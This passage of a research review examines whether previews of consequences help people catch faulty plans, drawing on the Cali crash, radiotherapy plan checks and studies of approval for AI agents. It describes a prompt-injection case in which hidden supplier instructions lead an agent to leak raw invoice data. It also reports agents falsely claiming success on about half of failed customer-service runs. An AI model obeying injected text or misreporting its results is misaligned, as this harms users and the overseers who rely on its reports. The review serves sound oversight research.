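Experiments that find no benefit may be less likely to reach a journal, which would make published estimates too high on average. Suppose a display has a true benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, and many laboratories test it by comparing two groups of 20 people. A result in favour of the display would be statistically significant only if the observed benefit were at least 0.64. If journals published only these results, every published estimate would be more than three times the true benefit. Pooling the estimates wouldn't correct the error, because all of them would be too high.

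Journals do publish some null results on transparency. Short lists five experiments that found no gain in accuracy, two of which appeared after van de Merwe and colleagues' review. She adds that no study has reported a reliable fall in accuracy. This suggests that fuller displays seldom seriously reduce overall accuracy, though a rise in correct acceptances could hide a fall in correct rejections.

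A null result can also be reported as a success. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), the Western Australian experiment with the calculator, found no gain in accuracy, but its abstract describes transparency as beneficial because people checked the automation less and decided faster. Whether a reviewer would count this experiment as a success therefore depends on whether they count favourable conclusions or gains in accuracy.

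Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers and excluded technical reports. This rule helps keep out poor experiments, but it may also keep out sound ones that found no effect. It would exclude Short's thesis, which describes two experiments in which a total of 371 people used automated snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school. Transparency tended to help most when the forecasts were less reliable.

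Published papers can still leave out results a reviewer needs. One of the 17 experiments measured workload in two ways but reported neither result. Rajabiyazdi names incomplete and selective reporting as a limitation of her meta-analysis, and she had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the studies.

Correct rejections are especially easy to miss in a review, because reviewers can't calculate their rate from an overall accuracy score. They could if researchers published, for each display, how many right and wrong plans people saw and how many of each they accepted.

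## Accidents, surveys and records of plan review

The people in all the experiments in these reviews knew they were being studied. Accident reports, surveys and error logs from ordinary work describe real decisions with serious consequences, but they seldom record how many faulty plans people approved.

### A wrong turn on the way to Cali

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain at night while descending towards Cali, Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no fault. Aeronautica Civil's official *Cali Accident Report* (1996) attributes the accident mainly to how the crew planned the approach and used the flight management computer.

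The flight was about two hours late. Roughly five minutes before the crash, the controller offered the crew a runway they could approach directly from the north, without flying past the airport and turning back. The pilots accepted after a four-second discussion. They then had to descend faster, find a new chart and reprogram the computer at the same time.

The new chart used the letter R for Rozo, a radio beacon just short of the runway. One of the pilots entered R in the computer to fly straight there. The computer listed 12 beacons with that letter, starting with the nearest, but Rozo was not among them. Colombia had assigned R to both Rozo and Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the database reserved it for Romeo. To select Rozo, a pilot had to type its full name. The pilot chose the first beacon on the list, Romeo, about 130 miles away.

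The computer changed the route only after a pilot pressed an "execute" button, so this was management by consent. Until then, it showed the proposed route on the map as a dashed white line. When investigators entered R in a simulator, the line ran off the map towards the east-northeast. When they pressed the button, the line became solid and the aircraft turned to follow it. Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned* (1998), an analysis by David Simmon, puts the previewed turn at 110 degrees to the left, although the airport was almost straight ahead.

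#### Whether anyone checked the line

Aeronautica Civil concludes that the pilot executed the change without verifying it or getting the other pilot's agreement, although the airline's rules required both. No recording shows this directly. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US accident investigators, notes that the flight recorder did not store the pilots' entries or their map settings. Nobody can therefore be certain what was on either pilot's screen.

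The timing is the best evidence that nobody checked. At 21:37:29 the captain asked to fly direct to Rozo. The controller began to answer seven seconds later, and the aircraft began to turn seven seconds after that. The computer needs a second or two to start a turn, so the pilot probably pressed the button before the controller had finished speaking. Simmon sees this as automatic behaviour, a practised action done without much thought.

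The accounts differ on how long the turn went unnoticed, partly because they measure different things. Aeronautica Civil gives about a minute, as does *Boeing 757-223*, a later summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. According to Simmon, the first sign of confusion came after 66 seconds, when the first officer asked where they were. Ladkin (1996), in *News on the Accident to AA965 near Cali, Colombia*, uses Boeing's account to count 87 seconds until the crew overrode the programmed route. The NTSB counts 98 seconds until the aircraft stopped turning left.

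The turn therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for just over a minute. At the speed Simmon gives, the aircraft descended over about five nautical miles in that time. The map continued to show the route after the crew approved it, so they could have noticed the error then as well as before.

#### What the preview left out

The crew then turned right, back towards the runway, but a mountain was now in the way. Checking the dashed line could have prevented the earlier wrong turn, but the map did not show terrain, so neither that line nor the solid one could have shown the pilots that the mountain was there.

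Earlier, when the captain told the computer to fly direct to Cali, it deleted the points in between, including Tulua, the beacon where the approach began. The crew flew past Tulua without realising and later tried to find it ahead of them. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator experiment had similar trouble noticing when the automation did more than they had asked. A message that Tulua was about to be deleted might have helped more than a drawing of the new route.

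### What one accident can show

The Cali accident shows that experienced pilots can approve a faulty route even when an accurate preview is available. This kind of fault should be the easiest to catch with a preview, because the computer correctly predicted a route that the crew did not want. The NTSB considered the map easier to use and less prone to error than comparing the beacon's coordinates, but a pilot still had to look at the map before pressing the button.

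One accident can't show how often previews work. A crew that sees a dashed line going the wrong way can cancel the change and continue, and investigators have no reason to write a report. If one wrong entry leads to an accident, crews may have made 100 wrong entries and caught 99 with the help of previews, or they may have made only one and the preview didn't help.

The effect of the preview is also hard to isolate from everything else that went wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation's analysis lists 27 errors, including ambiguous instructions from the controllers and a missing approach briefing. The crew was also hurried, which fits the laboratory finding that people catch fewer errors when they have less time. But we can't tell from one flight whether the same pilots would have checked the line with another minute.

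Aeronautica Civil thinks the Cali pilots had probably received training about a similar accident, but it did not prevent theirs. The airline had taught more than 95% of its pilots about a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which the crew also lost track of their position while working with the flight computer.

The terrain alarm on Flight 965 gave the crew only about 13 seconds' warning. After the accident, regulators required newer systems that compare the aircraft's position with a terrain database and warn much earlier. The FAA credits these systems with greatly reducing crashes of this kind. Unlike a silent preview, an alarm can alert a crew that isn't checking the map. Airlines were also improving their training in those years, so the new systems may not account for the whole reduction.

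### What pilots prefer

Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical.

Part of this shift makes sense if pilots weigh the effort of checking against the loss it prevents, because checking is harder under a high workload and prevents less loss on a less critical task. Time pressure also makes checking harder, but it can make errors more likely too. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, observe that poorly designed technology tends to add work at the busiest or most critical moments. Pilots may therefore be most willing to let the automation act alone when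 they are most likely to have given it a wrong instruction.

In the same survey, 78.2% of pilots (about 161 people, if everyone answered the question) said that automation had surprised them at some point. The figure shows that surprises are common across a career, but not how often they happen, because a pilot surprised once in 20 years counts the same as one surprised every month.

Pilots can also report only the surprises they noticed, so the share whose automation had done something unexpected could be higher than 78.2%. For example, a pilot who never discovered that the computer had deleted an altitude restriction would not have reported it.

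Pilots can prefer management by consent and still use it poorly, as they did when they allowed faulty actions in Olson and Sarter's simulator experiment. Many pilots in the survey also said that overriding automation, a control they valued, was too easy, too difficult or both. The survey is good evidence about which arrangements pilots would accept, but not about which would catch the most errors.

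### Reviewing radiotherapy plans

Hospitals provide better figures on the share of errors that people catch. In radiotherapy, software calculates how to aim radiation at a tumour, and a medical physicist usually reviews the plan before treatment. The plan includes a forecast of the dose to the tumour and nearby organs, so physicists already have a consequence display. Studies of their reviews measure how many errors they catch with the display, but not how much it helps.

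Reviewing a plan after treatment has begun is less useful. *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* argues that catching an error in the first week can reduce the harm but not prevent it.

Plan review is laborious. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites an estimate of about 270 steps from consultation to treatment, about 100 of them in planning, and a count of at least 11 software functions in a standard clinic. Physicists have to move between several systems and check many values by hand, so a display that brought the relevant facts together could save them a lot of searching.

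*Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites two estimates of how well physicists' reviews before treatment work. Ford and colleagues found that they catch 63% of errors, and Gopan and colleagues found that they caught 67% of a set of 113. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* gives 60% as the best possible result, even if the physicist performs perfectly. The other two estimates are slightly higher, so 60% can't be a limit everywhere, but even a careful reviewer may well miss some errors because nothing in the available information reveals them.

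Ford and colleagues also found that a combination of checks, including reviews by physicians and therapists, caught 97% of errors before they affected a patient. If both of their figures refer to the same errors, physicists alone would have missed 37 of every 100 errors, and the other checks caught 34 of those 37.

#### Checklists for automated plans

Nealon and colleagues tested whether a checklist would help physicists review plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program that outlines organs and designs treatments automatically. The checklist covered known ways the program could fail. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans without the checklist and, two weeks later, ten different plans with it. Half the plans in each set contained planted errors.

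The physicists caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the list and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. In the largest gain Nealon and colleagues describe, detection of plans whose overall dose was too high or too low rose from 25% to 75%. But everyone used the list second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The physicists also found the 90-item list too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainees. The eight without the list caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with it caught 21 of 30 (70%). The difference was not statistically reliable. It may also be smaller than these totals suggest, because the paper gives an average of 2.9 errors caught per trainee without the list, or about 23 of 40. The researchers assigned trainees at random, but some of those given the list dropped out, which may have left the more committed ones in that group.

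The checklist showed reviewers where to look, much as the uncertainty notes did in the base-defence experiments, but it added no forecast. Both results suggest that people catch more errors when they know what to check. But Nealon and colleagues do not report how often physicists wrongly questioned a correct plan, so the checklist may have worked partly by making them more suspicious of every plan.

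#### Catching errors by questioning everything

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, also counted unnecessary objections. Five physicists reviewed 20 prostate cancer plans from a later version of the same program. The researchers had deliberately entered a wrong prescription, a wrong margin or both for five of the patients. The margin is a strip around the tumour or organ that also receives the full dose, in case the patient moves or the aim is slightly off.

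Physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, according to the paper, and never questioned a correct one. Their results for margins were very different. The table is based on the percentages that Court and colleagues report.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, of 4 | Correct margins accepted, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two who did not comment on margins | 0 | 16 |
| Third | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 |
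| Fifth | 4 | 10 |

The last three physicists all had a perfect rate of correct rejection, but the third of them also questioned 14 of the 16 correct margins. In a busy clinic, colleagues might soon ignore objections from someone who objected to nearly everything. A high rate of correct rejection is therefore misleading unless the rate of correct acceptance is reported with it.

The dose forecast did little to help physicists notice the wrong margins because it used the same margins as the plan. The clinic's rules required 98% of the prostate target to receive at least 57 gray, the unit of radiation dose. For the plans with wrong margins, the typical forecast was 59.0 gray, which looked safe. With the correct margin, it was 56.2 gray, below the minimum. As in the Western Australian vehicle task, the error was in the figures that reviewers might use to check the plan.

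Court and colleagues tried two ways of making wrong margins easier to spot. They included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the name of the treatment area for half of the patients, and later added a reference outline for the other half. They conclude that neither cue helped. Two of the three physicists who checked margins accepted more correct ones when the names included a label. But everyone reviewed those plans second and each set had only eight correct margins, so practice or chance could explain the difference.

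Nobody had told the physicists about the labels, and they may not have expected a name to include a margin. The pilots Olson describes likewise checked only for what they expected.

An independent calculation also caused problems. One physicist redrew the margins in other software, but two programs can draw slightly different outlines from the same instructions. A reviewer who doesn't know how much difference to expect may mistake a harmless mismatch for an error.

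The participants suggested preventing wrong margins earlier, with default values and a warning when someone changes them. Court and colleagues have not yet tested these measures.

### Checking spacecraft plans

Spacecraft teams also review plans before sending commands, and software can do part of the checking. Planners for NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity used a program called MAPGEN to arrange activities within energy and timing limits. Such a program can forecast how much energy a plan will use and identify conflicting activities.

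Software is well suited to finding conflicts with written rules, such as scheduling two activities together when they can't run at the same time. People still have to decide whether the plan serves the right goal and whether the energy estimate is believable. Counting the conflicts the software found would not show how well the planners made these judgments, because they might have found the same conflicts without the software or missed others it did not check for.

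### What workplace records leave out

Even a carefully kept error log can be hard to interpret. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* describes a radiotherapy clinic that introduced a program to check plans automatically. In the next six months, physicists recorded 184 errors on 44 days, or about four a day, which was close to the rate before the program.

The types of error did change. Physicists found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose and over 70% fewer involving bolus, a material placed on the skin to adjust the dose. Prescription errors remained common because staff still entered prescriptions by hand.

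The steady daily total does not show whether the clinic became safer. The number of errors that reviewers find is the number made multiplied by the share caught. If staff make 100 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, the log contains 60 and 40 get through. If staff then make 75 errors and reviewers catch 80%, the log still contains 60, but only 15 get through. The total could also stay the same if reviewers became less careful while staff made more errors.

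Logs omit errors that nobody noticed, so estimates such as 63% or 67% depend on how researchers compiled the full list. If they counted only errors that someone eventually found, the true share caught could be lower. The same problem affects any record of approvals, including approvals for AI agents.

Changes at work also tend to happen together. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* draws on six years' experience and recommends using automatic checks, a standard plan document and checklists together. Such a record can't show how much each measure contributed, though the advice may be good for a clinic. Staff also gain experience or leave over six years. In the other clinic, only some of the physicists kept the log, so a change in who recorded errors could also have affected the totals.

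Nealon and colleagues plan to give new users of the planning software test cases with known errors before letting them use it for treatment. A clinic could also occasionally slip such cases into the normal queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a patient. It would then have the missing count of how many faulty plans its reviewers had seen and how many they had approved during ordinary work.

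## Studies of AI agents that ask users to approve a plan

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a computer's command line. Companies that make agents can study approval by recording their users' decisions, and researchers can study it by inserting a faulty request among ordinary ones. Only one of the studies below directly tests whether stating an action's consequences helps people refuse it.

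### What an agent shows before it acts

Some agents ask users to approve a whole plan, written as a list of steps, while others ask about one action at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some agents ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user to guess what they are approving, while others show the exact command and explain why it might be risky. A few tools let the user approve everything in a session at once.

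Showing the exact action doesn't always reveal its effects. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) favours agents that work in a text window, because every proposed action appears there as readable text. But a request to run "python3 setup.py" is readable too, and approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 incident reports. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had acted under automatic approval, and in 31, the request for approval was uninformative.

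Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate photos from a shared folder and then email the family. A preview could show that the agent will delete 412 photos, six of which have no other copy, and send one email to four people. It could also show that the job will take two minutes and cost nothing, and that the user can restore the photos for 30 days but can't recall the email. The user couldn't tell from the command alone that the agent would delete six photos that aren't duplicates. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched their wishes and whether they could undo it.

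Many coding tools make changes first and then ask the user to review them. *Semantic Commit* (2025) recommends letting users see where a change will have effects before the agent writes anything, so that they can back out early.

### Trial runs and the agent's own predictions

The six photos will appear in the preview only if a program has compared the files. An agent that is wrong about which photos are duplicates may write "this will remove 412 duplicates", repeating its mistake in the preview. A separate tool could run the deletion on a copy of the folder and list the files it removed.

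*DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated city, includes a tool called SimAct. It copies the current state of the city, plays out up to four candidate plans to the end of the day, and returns each plan's lateness, spending and energy margin. A consequence display would give a person the same information, but here an agent uses it. The copy includes only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and incidents it has already seen. If a road has closed without the agent's knowledge, the trial run will still treat it as open.

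*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes another kind of trial run, in which the agent completes a small version of the project before starting the full one. If the agent can't open an important library of papers, the user finds out early and can suggest another. Users then don't have to imagine every obstacle in advance, though the trial wouldn't reveal problems that arise only at full scale.

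An agent that misjudges the results of its finished work may also misjudge the results of a plan, although reporting an outcome is different from predicting one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. In tasks where only the agent controlled the system, agents wrongly reported success in 44% to 52% of failed runs. The figure was 3% in a set of tasks where a simulated user could check the system's state.

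Trial runs cannot show some consequences. A tool can show an email's text and recipients, for example, but not how the recipients will react. None of these studies measures whether people catch more errors with a trial run than with an agent's own prediction.

### When a plausible plan is wrong

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested how people judge an agent's written plan. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced mostly poor plans. Each participant worked on six everyday tasks. An agent based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were faulty. About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. Independently of that, about half could check and correct each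 action during the task.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans and so all judged the same ones. Its last column covers only the 63 of them who also couldn't correct the agent's actions.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 84% | 0% |
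| Pay off a credit card | Faulty | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the faulty ones, a sensitivity (d′) of zero. They had no way to refuse a plan, so they were giving opinions rather than approvals. Trusting a faulty plan wasn't always a bad judgment, because the credit card plan fell short of the researchers' standard but usually worked.

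The currency plan was the clearest failure. The user had asked for two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but the plan looks complete when read as ordinary English. A list of the agent's predicted actions would have shown one exchange instead of two. He and colleagues suggest displaying predicted actions beside each step, but did not test this.

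The plan was right, but the trip failed because the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. This is an example of the gap between plan and execution that Data & Society describes. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most still let a wrong result through.

Editing raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged good plans, which they couldn't have done if they could only accept or refuse them. In the alarm task, the success rate was 89% to 95% for those who had to use the original plan and 75% to 82% for those who could edit it. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

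### Stating what an action will complete

The closest test of a consequence display is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

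Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The simplest screen briefly described the action, and the next added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but joined them into a statement of the consequence. For the auditor's file, the statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

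The sensitivity and bias figures in the table are rough because they come from group totals.

| | Short description | Exact action | Restriction and log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 92% | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| Correct rejection | 45% | 57% | 68% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

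Unlike the Western Australian students, people with screens that showed more information refused many more bad requests and were less inclined to agree. This may be because the screens accurately described actions that conflicted with the user's wishes, as they did in the base-defence experiments.

Most of the improvement appeared before the consequence statement was added. The two simpler screens left out the user's restriction, so some of the gain at the third screen may come from showing reviewers the rule they had to apply. The fairest test of the consequence statement compares the last two screens, which presented the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 forbidden requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the statement. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point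 worsening. With 20 people per screen, the study was too small to establish whether the statement helped.

The statement did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of files, each made from the one before.

#### The cost when bad requests are rare

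In real use, far fewer than half of an agent's requests are likely to be forbidden. Suppose ten in every 1,000 are, and people approve and refuse requests at the same rates as in the study. With the short description, they would approve five or six forbidden requests and refuse about 83 permitted ones. With the consequence statement, they would approve two or three forbidden requests and refuse about 140 permitted ones. They would catch about three more forbidden requests, but they would also refuse nearly 60 more permitted ones and take about twice as long over each decision. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft. The study's figures for permitted requests are uncertain, so the number of extra refusals might be smaller.

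#### When the preview is incomplete

All the consequence statements in the user study were correct. In a separate test without users, the monitoring program behind them detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it had too little evidence for the other six. Nobody yet knows what people do when a statement leaves out a violation. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong statements.

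The same program could also block actions without asking anyone. This cut the number of runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate jobs completed fell only from 104 to 100. If software can recognise violations this well, human review is most useful where the software is unsure. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to the user and pointing out what evidence is missing.

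### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's earlier figure that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

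These approval rates alone can't show that people are careless. Suppose five of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user refuses 30. Those 30 might include all five dangerous requests, along with 25 safe ones that weren't needed, or they might all be safe. The approval rate is 97% either way. To judge how careful users are, we need to know how many of the dangerous requests they refused.

Users also see only a selected subset of requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A change from 93% to 97% could reflect less attention from users, better agents, or a different mix of requests.

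Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more critically. Users may also reject a sound plan because they want something different. A study by He and colleagues found that people who read plans could be very poor at spotting faulty ones.

#### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew it was a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier that reviews actions in place of the user blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

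The classifier blocked 937 commands, and testers refused only six that it had allowed. Blocking every command that either the classifier or a tester rejected would have raised the total to 943. The human check therefore added very little, at least when the approval requests were ordinary and the commands plainly dangerous.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start. Randomizing when each tester saw the dangerous command would help separate these explanations, if every tester worked through the same number of requests.

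The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also using the results to justify making automated review the default, and the published account doesn't say how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands. Still, these problems are unlikely to fully explain a refusal rate as low as 13.6%. The experiment did not include a preview of consequences, so it didn't test whether one would have helped the testers catch more.

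### Asking less often

If repeated requests make people careless, sending fewer should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of handling permissions with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

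One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and asked about the other ten. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules set in advance |
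|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, and its members saw only actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of receiving fewer requests.

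In the group whose requests a model had filtered, seven of ten requests were excessive, compared with seven of 18 for people who approved everything. Based on the findings on rare targets, the filtered group would be expected to refuse more of the excessive requests, but it did not. These participants may not have realised that the filter had raised the proportion of excessive requests.

Plain descriptions of consequences did not stop people from approving excessive actions. Every request described the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Among people who approved every action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport and 35% allowed the agent to read private messages. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user can welcome a $12 insurance policy they did not request. Yan counts them as failures to keep the agent to its task, whether or not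 the user wanted the action.

Grouping several steps into one check is another way to reduce interruptions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at intermediate points. The study used a mathematical model to place the intermediate checks so as to minimise the expected total time, balancing time spent checking against time spent redoing work when a mistake is found late. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and average completion time fell by 13.54%. Participants were checking steps that the agent had already taken, so the results are better evidence about limiting the damage from mistakes than about preventing them.

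A clearer record of those steps may not improve judgment either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company checked answers produced by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

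### What carries over from the older experiments

An AI agent's plan is usually harder to mark as right or wrong than a choice between two vehicles. Students in the vehicle task had explicit weights and one correct answer, but a request such as "sort out my trip" leaves much of the goal unstated, so two users could reasonably disagree about whether a plan is faulty. Researchers can still add clear violations of the request to a plan, but these may be easier to recognise than misunderstandings in ordinary use.

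The outcomes are also harder to compute. A planner can estimate fuel from distance and speed, while the effects of running a script may depend on thousands of lines of code. Users also often have nothing like the students' map. Someone who asks an agent to summarise 40 documents wants to avoid reading them, so comparing the summary with the originals would defeat the purpose.

Users have one source of information that the agent lacks, their own knowledge of what they want. This should make them better at noticing that an agent is about to email the wrong person than that it has misread a spreadsheet. A stated restriction could expose most of the forbidden requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues. An experiment that also planted factual errors in the preview would show whether the advantage disappears, as the older results suggest.

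| Older finding | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|
| Fuller displays mainly raise correct acceptance | Tested once, with the opposite result |
| An accurate display helps people refuse plans that conflict with what they know | Supported by one small study |
| People can become more confident without becoming more accurate | Found in one study of 12 people |
| People catch fewer errors as a session goes on | Consistent with Anthropic's figures, but not isolated from differences between testers |
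| People miss more faults when faults are rare | Carried over, since no study varied the rate on its own |
| A forecast that repeats the planner's error can mislead | Carried over |
| Specific notes about uncertainty help people refuse bad plans | Carried over |
| Time pressure reduces the number of errors caught | Carried over |
| Higher stakes encourage checking | Carried over |

He et al. included tasks with higher and lower stakes, but all three high-risk tasks had faulty plans and all three low-risk tasks had good ones. Their results therefore can't show whether people would have checked the same plan more carefully if a mistake could have done more harm.
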